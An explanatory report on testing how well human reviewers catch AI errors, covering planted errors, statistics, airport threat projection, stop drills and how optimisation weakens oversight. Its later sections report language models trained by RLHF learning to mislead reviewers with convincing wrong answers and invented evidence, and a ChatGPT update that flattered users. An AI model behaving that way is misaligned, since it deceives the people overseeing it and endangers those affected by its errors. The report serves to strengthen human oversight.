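The test's result depends on which types of error the hospital plants. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as badly on omissions as on factual errors. AI reviewers are much worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught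 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. If the hospital uses AI to help its doctors check drafts, a test without omissions would make that combination look safer than it is.

Asking the drafting model to make the mistakes may not work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, tried this for a test of how well people work with AI. In all five attempts, the model refused to state a falsehood, and it sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planted error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied.

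The hospital also has to decide what counts as catching an error. A doctor who deletes a whole paragraph because she dislikes its style may remove the planted error without noticing it. To distinguish accidental removals from detection, the hospital can record whether she corrected the specific error or gave it as her reason for the deletion.

The hospital can calculate the false override rate from its quarterly sample. If the experts found 360 correct drafts and the doctors changed 18 of them for the worse, the rate is 5%. Peh and colleagues recommend including statements that are true but surprising, such as a resting pulse of 38 in a healthy cyclist. Without them, a reviewer who deletes everything unusual would get an excellent score.

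### What 45 catches out of 60 mean

Suppose the hospital plants 60 major errors and the doctors catch 45. The catch rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (60) and z is 1.96. The result is about 63% to 84%.

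Under its risk record, the hospital must suspend the tool if the catch rate falls below 80%. Since 80% lies inside the interval, the test doesn't show whether the doctors meet this minimum. It does show that they fall short of the 90% the hospital requires for approval.

With 60 planted errors, the doctors would have to catch at least 55 for the whole interval to lie above 80%, and 41 or fewer for it to lie below. Any result from 42 to 54 would not show whether their true catch rate is above or below 80%. A team with a true catch rate of 85% would catch 55 or more only about one time in ten, so a test this small will often fail to show that reviewers exceed 80% even when they do. Planting 300 errors would narrow the interval around a 75% result to between 70% and just under 80%.

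The formula also assumes that each catch is independent of the others, but errors that one doctor reviews are not. If 12 doctors review five planted errors each, one careless doctor can miss all five. A modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same doctor would make the 60 errors worth only about

60 ÷ [1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 43

independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 60% to 86%. It is therefore better to spread the errors over many doctors than to test a few doctors intensively.

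As in its quarterly review, the hospital should suspend the tool at 75% even though the result is uncertain. A stricter rule requiring the whole interval to lie above 80% would protect patients better but would also suspend some tools that are good enough.

### Why severe errors need their own test

An overall catch rate can hide a failure on the errors that matter most. Suppose that 10 of the 60 planted errors could kill a patient and the other 50 could cause lesser harm. If the doctors catch 42 of the 50 and only 3 of the 10, their overall catch rate is 75%, but their rate on the potentially fatal errors is 30%, with an interval from 11% to 60%.

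This can easily happen because the most dangerous error may be the hardest to see. A missing "not" or an extra zero changes very little on the screen, whereas a clumsy sentence about the patient's job is obvious but harmless.

Ten severe errors are too few to show that the doctors catch at least 95% of such errors, even if they catch all ten. If the true catch rate is c, the chance of catching all n errors is cⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%, the hospital needs 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 59 errors with no misses. Peh and colleagues similarly warn that five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 45%.

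Severe errors are too rare to turn up reliably in a random sample, so the hospital has to plant them far more often than they occur and report separately how often reviewers catch them.

### What airports have learned

Airports have long run a version of this test, called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer, or *screener*, notices it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who miss too large a share of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

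Screeners usually detect most projected threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of them. Earlier studies elsewhere found rates of about 80% to 90%.

Riz à Porta and colleagues then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The screeners considered 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

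Unrealistic threats are generally easier to notice, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would detect. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. Similarly, a hospital could trust a difference between two clinics more than the 75% figure, if both clinics get the same kinds of planted error.

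Threat projection also changes the performance it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports project threats partly to keep screeners alert. This is a benefit if the projections never stop. But if a hospital planted errors for only one week a year, its doctors might be more careful that week, and the catch rate would be a poor guide to their performance during the rest of the year.

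### Seeing better or rejecting more

A high catch rate can mean that a reviewer is good at recognising errors or that she changes almost everything. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer can tell wrong drafts from correct ones. Her *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she intervenes. The usual measure of sensitivity is

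d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Suppose three doctors each review 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| False override rate | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Wrong drafts missed | 25 | 10 | 10 |
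| Correct drafts changed for the worse | 45 | 135 | 45 |

Dr B catches more errors than Dr A because she needs less evidence before she changes something. By this measure, she is no better than Dr A at recognising errors, but Dr C is. A stern warning about AI mistakes might make Dr A perform like Dr B, but the hospital would probably have to give her more time, better information or more practice for her to perform like Dr C.

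Dr B may still be the better reviewer for the hospital. She misses 15 fewer errors than Dr A but spoils 90 more correct drafts, so she is the better choice if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a spoiled draft. The best criterion depends on these harms and on how often the AI is wrong. In the model that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses, a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the AI is less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether a new design has shifted people's criterion.

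*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports an experiment in which 31 professional screeners judged some bags as they would at work and cleared others only if they recognised every object as harmless. The analysis left out ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. For the other 21, the stricter rule raised the hit rate on weapons they knew from training from 79% to 90%, but it also raised false alarms from 9% to 25% and the average time to clear a harmless bag from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. These screeners flagged more bags, but their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not improve.

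In fact d′ fell, from 2.25 to 2.01, which would suggest that extra care made the screeners worse. Sterchi and colleagues argue that d′ is misleading here. It assumes that harmless and dangerous bags vary equally in how suspicious they look, whereas dangerous bags probably vary more because some weapons are harder to recognise. They recommend also calculating

dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)],

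with s = 0.5 for this kind of task. By that measure Dr B scores 2.28 and Dr A only 1.89, so Dr B does seem to see errors better. It isn't clear which measure suits doctors who read text. The hospital should always report the two rates themselves and treat either summary as a rough guide. If a doctor catches every planted error, z becomes infinite. A common correction adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

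A deployer that uses AI to review AI output also needs to measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models recommendations to check, some with a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, and in 98% of the catches they named the actual error. But the model most prone to false alarms went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them. The two most advanced models barely reacted to these accounts. A company that measured only the catch rate would have considered all five models almost perfect.

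### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. The hospital can check this by asking experts who don't know which drafts were altered to pick them out of a pile in which half are altered. If they are right about half the time, they are probably guessing. The hospital can also compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors in its quarterly sample. In the earlier example, doctors corrected 34 of 40 real errors (85%) and 45 of 60 planted ones (75%). The planted errors might have been too hard to catch, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance.

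Planted errors may also make doctors suspicious. A doctor who expects them may reread every draft, which helps patients if she has time, or she may start changing correct statements, which would show up in the false override rate. Planting a few errors all year round, as airports do, at least makes test conditions the same as normal ones.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes staff time, but less than finding real errors does. If two experts each spend ten minutes preparing an error and the doctor spends four minutes on the correction afterwards, 60 errors take 24 hours. If the two experts instead each spent five minutes per draft checking 2,000 drafts, they would need more than 330 hours, although they would find about 200 errors, all of them real. Doctors may resent the tests however little time they take, so the hospital should agree on the rules with them first.

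The most serious objection is that a planted error could harm someone. Holding back the note keeps the error out of the patient's record, but the doctor may still act on it. If she believes a false "no known allergies", she might prescribe penicillin before she signs the note. So the hospital should not plant errors that could affect treatment before it corrects them. It can test potentially fatal errors with invented patients in a training session, though doctors will be more alert there. A benefits office can test its reviewers more easily by planting entirely invented claims, as long as it removes them before any payment or letter goes out.

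The UK ICO's *Human review*, part of its advice on AI and data protection, also lists "mystery shopping" among the options for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. It describes exercises with deliberately misleading information, but the wording is unclear and it gives no method, sample size or target.

### Blind second review

In a *blind second review*, another person decides the same case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. No errors are planted, so the cases are realistic and the test puts nobody at risk. If the second reviewer doesn't see the AI's output either, the review can also reveal errors that the first reviewer accepted because the output made them persuasive.

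If two people review the same drafts independently, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose Dr A finds 30 errors and Dr B finds 28, with 21 errors on both lists. Dr A found 21 of Dr B's 28, which suggests that she catches about 75% of all errors. Her 30 errors would then be 75% of a total of about 40. Together the doctors found 30 + 28 − 21 = 37, so they both missed about three.

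This works only if the errors that one doctor misses are no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, a well-hidden omission is hard for everyone to find. The two lists then overlap more than the method assumes, so it overestimates the share of errors each doctor catches. This method would have missed the seven omissions that no AI system found in Litvak's experiment, which Litvak knew about only because he had planted them.

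When reviewers disagree, someone else has to decide who is right, which adds to the cost. A second check is also of little use if the second reviewer relies on the first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught invented court cases in the lawyer's filing. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside.

### What override logs can prove

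The ICO expects organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also expects them to have a process for reviewing decisions again and overturning them, for example if a reviewer has made a mistake. This guidance is more useful than NIST's action MS-4.2-004, which ties overrides to content provenance.

Logs take little effort to collect and cover all the work. A deployer can use them to see, for example, that one officer overrides 8% of drafts while her colleague overrides none, or that most overrides in March concerned the same misread payslip. Experts can then check a sample of the overrides for the deployer to find out how many were justified.

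Although logs leave out the errors that nobody noticed, they can set an upper limit on the catch rate. It can't be higher than

override rate ÷ error rate,

because even if every override were justified, the reviewer could have caught no more errors than she overrode. If experts have found that 10% of drafts are wrong and an officer overrides 3%, she catches at most 30% of the errors. Override logs can therefore prove that review is failing but, like acceptance rates, never that it works.

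*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies also record when they discovered each defect in AI-generated work: during review, after review but before use, or after use. Suppose the hospital learns of 40 major errors in a year. Doctors found 34 before signing the notes, another clinician found four before acting on them, and two were discovered only after treatment. The apparent catch rate is 85%, but the true rate is lower if other errors were never discovered.

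### READY: a number for human review

In many workflows, reviewers see only the cases that software sends them, so their catch rate is just one part of the result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring detection from end to end. If a monitor covers 95% of an AI agent's actions and flags 90% of the problems it sees, and people recognise 75% of the flagged problems, the whole arrangement catches

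0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 64%,

apart from anything people find without the monitor's help.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply the same logic to the decision whether to deploy an AI agent. Their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), requires an organisation either to measure how often human review leads to a correct result or to state openly what it assumes. In their example, an agent audits patients' records. It might have to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and say how confident it is. The system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician. Then

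reliability = (share accepted × success among accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success of review).

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases with known answers. They used half of the cases to choose the threshold for each system that required the least human review while exceeding the reliability target by at least five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound of its reliability reached the target.

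The target was 76%, and the researchers assumed that review would succeed in 90% of cases. Fifteen systems qualified, but they needed very different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was

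(0.704 × 0.837) + (0.296 × 0.90) ≈ 0.856,

with a lower bound of 82.6%.

GLM-5.2's estimate of 76.2% was above the target, but it failed because the lower bound, 72.5%, was below it. It sent so few cases to review that it would have failed even with perfect reviewers. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, which left no case fully automated.

READY also gives the lowest success rate of review at which a system would still qualify. This was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A deployer can compare these figures with tests of its own reviewers, but the success of review isn't the same as the catch rate, since some of the cases that reach a reviewer are already right. Suppose the agent is wrong in half of the cases it passes on, and the reviewer has a false override rate of 5%. If she catches 75% of the errors and always corrects them properly, her success rate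 is

(0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 85%,

which is enough for both systems. If she catches only a third, as the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues did at best, it is 64%, and neither system qualifies.

No clinician reviewed these cases, so the 90% is only an assumption. It is also the same for every case, although the ones that reach a reviewer may be harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge both points, and their confidence bounds cover only what they measured. Their reliability target of 76% was also modest, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. When they raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. No system could exceed 90% reliability, because that was the assumed reliability of human review.

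### Stop drills

A reviewer who recognises a serious fault may still be unable to stop the system in time. To find out, the hospital can run a drill in which someone reports an invented fault and an observer notes the time of each step. A night drill for the drafting tool might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A nurse gets a test report that drafts are mixing up patients |
| 02:07 | She finds the stop procedure and calls the number |
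| 02:26 | A manager with the authority to stop the tool calls back and gives the order |
| 02:29 | The IT department disables the tool |
| 02:41 | The last open session stops producing drafts |

Stopping the tool took 41 minutes, but only three of them passed between the order and the shutdown. A test of the stop button alone would have missed the 19 minutes without a manager and the 12 minutes in which open sessions kept working. The delay matters more for an AI agent that acts by itself, because an agent that sends 20 messages a minute would send 820 in that time. The observer should therefore also count what the system did after the order, including actions already in a queue.

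The drill should continue until people have taken over the work. The ICO suggests having a fallback option, agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system, and being able to switch to a partly or fully manual process. The hospital would learn little about its manual process from a ten-minute interruption. If writing notes by hand adds four minutes per patient, a doctor with 30 patients needs two extra hours, and the backlog appears only at the end of the day. If an agent stops halfway through a task, staff also need to know which messages it has sent and which payments it has made. Gaube and colleagues note that a person must be sufficiently aware of the situation to take over safely.

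A drill that starts with a clear report doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the fault or dared to act on it. Real faults may also be confusing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a surge of flagged actions could greatly increase how long people take to review and fix problems. In some drills, the hospital could send 50 alerts at once, with only one requiring a stop.

The hospital should run some unannounced drills at night. On wards where a sudden stop could hurt a patient, it should drill on a copy of the system or have extra staff standing by.

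## How optimising a system for deployment changes human review

A hospital that has tested its doctors with planted errors knows how well they review one version of the drafting tool under one set of working conditions, but it will probably change both before long. *Optimisation for deployment* means changing a model or workflow to make it cheaper, faster, more acceptable to users or less dependent on human review. Such a change can reduce the number of errors the tool makes while increasing the number that go uncaught, because it may also affect which errors reach a person and how easy they are to notice.

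### The errors that remain after review

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool to draft 10,000 decisions. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, r the share of those wrong drafts that the office sends to a reviewer, and h the reviewer's catch rate. The tool makes 10,000 × e errors. The reviewer sees 10,000 × e × r of them and corrects 10,000 × e × r × h. Subtracting the corrected errors from the total and dividing by 10,000 gives

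residual error rate = e − (e × r × h) = e(1 − r × h).

At first an officer reviews every draft. The tool is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 70% of the errors, so the residual error rate is 0.05 × (1 − 1 × 0.7) = 1.5%.

The office then buys a better model that is wrong 3% of the time. To save money, it sends the officer only the drafts with low confidence scores, which include 60% of the errors. It also gives her less time for each draft, and her catch rate falls to 50%. The residual error rate is now 0.03 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.1%, so 40% more claimants receive a wrong decision even though the model makes 40% fewer errors.

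The same model could have improved the outcome. Suppose the office sends the officer enough drafts to include 80% of the errors and lets her use the time saved to read them for longer. If she used to check 400 drafts a day at 72 seconds each, she could check 100 a day at almost five minutes each. If her catch rate rises to 85%, the residual error rate is 0.03 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.85), or about 1.0%.

| Per 10,000 drafts | Old model, every draft reviewed | New model, less review | New model, better review |
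|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong drafts that no reviewer sees | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer misses | 150 | 90 | 36 |
| Residual error rate | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A manager who tracked only the model's accuracy and the hours spent on review would prefer the middle column.

With the new model, r × h must exceed 50% for the office to do better than its original 1.5%. If fewer than half of the errors reach the officer, the office does worse than before even if she catches every error she sees.

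The formula leaves out the errors reviewers introduce into correct drafts, which can change the result. Suppose the officer wrongly overrides 1% of the correct drafts she reads. When she read everything, that added 95 wrong decisions to the 150, for a total of 245. If the cheaper arrangement sends her 2,000 drafts, 1,820 of them correct, she wrongly overrides only 18, and the total is slightly lower, at 228. The two arrangements break even at a false override rate of about 0.8%, so the office needs to know the officer's actual rate before it decides.

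### Changing the model and changing the workflow

Optimising a system can change the model or the workflow around it. A deployer that tests only the model will miss the effects of a new workflow, since the model's answers may stay the same.

| Change | Made to | Possible effect on review |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the organisation's own texts | Model | Errors take on the house style, so fewer look odd |
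| Training on human approval | Model | Wrong answers become more convincing |
| Compression | Model | Different outputs are wrong, and stated confidence shifts |
| A provider's update | Model | Any of the above, perhaps without notice |
| Review of low-confidence cases only | Workflow | Confident errors reach nobody |
| Batching | Workflow | Reviewers can compare cases but may approve them all at once |
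| Time targets | Workflow | The same errors reach people who have less time to notice them |
| Automatic approval | Workflow | Errors take effect unless somebody objects |

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model to score well on the second. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, this training also rewards wrong answers that look right.

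In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human reviewers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reviewers judged the models' answers from before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced them. The reviewers had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

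| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests, as a stand-in for human ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The catch rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52%, close to the fall in the benefits office's cheaper arrangement. If 5% of outputs were wrong and all were reviewed, that fall alone would raise the residual error rate from 1.5% to 2.4%.

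Reviewers put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on average against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs often passed those tests and were harder to read. On the questions, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

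The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. Expert reviewers with an hour for each program might do much better. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a hospital today, but the experiment shows that the share of errors reviewers catch can fall by a third or more while the model's accuracy and the reviewers' effort stay the same.

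Later research complicates the explanation that models learn *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with users or flatter them) from human ratings because people like to hear that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports only a weak preference for agreeable answers across three sets of human ratings, and in one set raters often marked such answers down. A preference for agreement was also common where the user was right, which is harmless.

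The reward model may add to the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models also favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. Many deployers use an AI judge to choose between two versions of a tool, so these biases may lead them to choose the version whose errors are harder to catch.

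### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

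The ChatGPT model that an organisation's staff worked with changed over a weekend and changed back a few days later. If a doctor suggested a wrong diagnosis in that period, the model may have been more likely to agree with her than to correct her. Her review of its draft would then have been weaker too, because the draft matched what she already believed.

A deployer can easily miss this problem if its test cases contain no user mistakes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares a more and a less sycophantic version of a model. On questions built around a misconception, the less sycophantic version was rated more accurate 68% of the time and the more sycophantic one 23%. On open-ended questions, the difference was not statistically significant. The hospital should therefore include in its tests consultations where the doctor enters something false, such as a dose that contradicts the patient's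 medication list, and check whether the draft points out the conflict.

### Fine-tuning and learning from tired reviewers

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that reading the training data would not reveal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on neutral examples can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which other model generated the examples.

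The test in that study is simple enough for a deployer to copy. The model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects (for example, "That's wrong!"), and the researchers record whether the model gives up its answer. They used 1,000 questions and 11 objections, because some objections make the model give up its answer more often than others. The hospital could run the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

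Another problem arises if a hospital fine-tunes its tool on notes its doctors have signed, because this treats each signature as proof that the note was right. If tired doctors have signed notes with missing allergies, the model will learn from those notes too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which reviewers get tired and approve more, developers treat the approvals as success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed output that gets even less scrutiny. They argue that such a loop is plausible but have not measured one. To avoid it, the hospital could train only on notes that experts have checked independently.

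### Compression and stated confidence

*Compression* makes a model smaller so that it costs less to run. *Quantisation* does this by storing the model's numbers with less precision, and *pruning* does it by removing parts of the model. Suppliers usually cite a small difference in accuracy as evidence that a compressed model is as good as the original.

That evidence does little to show which answers are wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test. The share of items that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those.

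In one experiment, two methods of compressing the same model produced scores only 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet 9.1% of the answers were right with one method and wrong with the other, and for 8.5% it was the reverse.

Experienced reviewers learn where to look for errors, so they may miss more when compression changes the kinds of errors a tool makes. Suppose a tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 drafts both before and after compression, and doctors caught 70% of them before. If 200 of the errors are now of a new kind, and doctors catch only half of those and still 70% of the rest, they miss 190 errors instead of 150. The hospital would also have to replace its planted errors, since they imitate mistakes that the tool may no longer make.

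Compression can also worsen *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, from each of five small models. Accuracy often held up while calibration got worse. Explanations of which words had led to an answer also became less faithful to how the model had reached it, so they could mislead a reviewer who used them to check the answer.

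Quantisation can make a model's calibration worse or better. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which quantisation worsened calibration, especially on cases where the original model had been unsure, though researchers could correct the distortion afterwards. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), on models that combine images and text, reports that quantisation improved the calibration of some models, but that quantising the part that handles text nearly doubled the calibration error. A deployer therefore can't assume either that quantisation will make a model overconfident or that it won't.

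Calibration matters most when confidence determines whether a person reviews a draft. Suppose the benefits office sends every draft with a confidence below 80% to an officer. If compression raises the stated confidence of all drafts by ten points, those that used to score between 70% and 80% will skip review. The officer's workload will fall, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The office can fix this by raising the threshold to 90%. But if compression raises the confidence of wrong drafts relative to correct ones, no threshold will fully restore the original selection of drafts for review.

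A model may also guess when it should respond "I don't know." Suppose one model guesses at 60 of every 100 questions it can't answer correctly, while another guesses at 5. If an office passes every "I don't know" to a person, 40 of those questions reach a person with the first model and 95 with the second. An office that switches models for higher accuracy should therefore check whether the new one guesses more.

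### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Selective review depends on how well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. The READY study, in which Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on audits of patients' records, makes it possible to estimate this. They report each system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the half of cases it was most confident about. The share of errors in the other half is then

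r = 1 − (0.5 × error rate in the confident half) ÷ (overall error rate).

For Claude Sonnet 5, the less confident half of cases contains 1 − (0.5 × 0.163) ÷ 0.275 ≈ 70% of the errors. The share is 62% for GPT-5.4, which was about equally accurate, and 56% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. A random half of the cases would contain 50% of the errors on average, so a person who reviewed Gemini's less confident half would see only slightly more errors than someone who reviewed a random half.

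Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated (−0.12) with how well confidence ranked a system's own cases. If an office replaces its model with a more accurate one, the new model's confidence may therefore be a worse guide to which cases need review.

Selective review can also change the catch rate. In the office's cheaper arrangement, 9% of the drafts the officer sees are wrong (180 of 2,000), compared with 5% when she read everything. The higher error rate may keep her more alert, since people tend to miss rare targets. But drafts that get low confidence scores from a model may also be harder for people to judge, so the office can't assume that her old catch rate still applies.

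The office can only find out how many errors bypass the officer by checking drafts she never sees. Suppose experts check 400 of the 8,000 unreviewed drafts and find six errors, or 1.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.2%, or 55 to 259 errors in all 8,000. If the officer's pile contains 180 errors, then r, the share of all errors that reach her, could be from 41% to 77%. If the office stops these checks to save money, it can't calculate its residual error rate.

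### Batches, time targets and automatic approval

Batching means that a reviewer handles several outputs together. It can help, because an officer who sees twenty refusals side by side may notice that the tool has misread the same type of payslip in six of them. But much depends on the button at the bottom of the screen. If each draft has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a batch of twenty contains at least one is

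1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An officer who clicks "approve all" would usually approve at least one error, even though nearly every draft is right. The office could let her read drafts in batches but require a separate decision on each.

A time target affects h, the catch rate, but not e or r. When an office reviews every draft and 5% are wrong, each drop of ten percentage points in the catch rate adds half a point to the residual error rate, or 50 wrong decisions in 10,000. The office can compare those extra errors with the wages it saves. It should measure the drop rather than guess, because the first minute cut from a ten-minute review may barely lower the catch rate, while the last minute cut may lower it a lot.

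An office can approve drafts automatically by openly letting all high-confidence drafts through, or by default, for example if a draft takes effect unless someone objects within 24 hours. In the second case, the office's records may show that every draft went to an officer, but during a busy week or a holiday many drafts will take effect before she opens them. When calculating r, the office should count only the drafts that someone opened before the deadline.

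### Approving what agents do

People often have to approve an AI agent's actions while it works. An agent that edits a company's software might ask for permission to read a file, run a command or install a program dozens of times in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues call the result *approval fatigue*, in which users keep clicking "yes" to let the agent continue and stop paying attention to what they approve. They point out that the user is overseeing the agent while trying to finish a task, so a careful refusal delays the user's own work.

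Data from Anthropic suggest that refusals are rare. In March 2026, the company reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. An acceptance rate can't show overreliance by itself, but users who approve this often get very little practice at refusing.

Many users stop answering individual approval requests as they gain experience. In another analysis, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving each action in advance. That may be a sensible way to oversee work they can undo, but it is a poor way to prevent an irreversible action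 that takes one second.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They put most of their effort into preparation, such as listing files an agent must never delete or agreeing on a plan, and into checking the result.

To check faster, the developers used several shortcuts:

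- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One participant released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

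The reliance on tests is worrying because, in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong programs more likely to pass the tests that reviewers wrote. A shortcut that works with one version of a model may fail with the next, and developers would get no warning because the tests would still pass.

Repairs also add to the reviewer's work. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. If an agent writes 500 lines and revises them four times, a careful reviewer reads 2,500 lines. Many people would probably read the first version closely and only glance at the fifth, which is the one that goes into use.

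These interviews describe how some people work, but they don't measure how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. Some reviewed the work very strictly, including one who read and approved every line of any code that had to fit into a larger system.

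### The case for fewer, better-chosen approvals

If people approve almost everything, it may be safer to ask them less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and a user clicks through them all, stopping 30% of the harmful ones. The company then adds a filter that sends her only 20 requests, including 90% of the harmful ones, and lets the rest proceed without review. With more time for each request, she stops 80% of the harmful ones she sees. Together, she and the filter now stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful actions, with a tenth of the interruptions.

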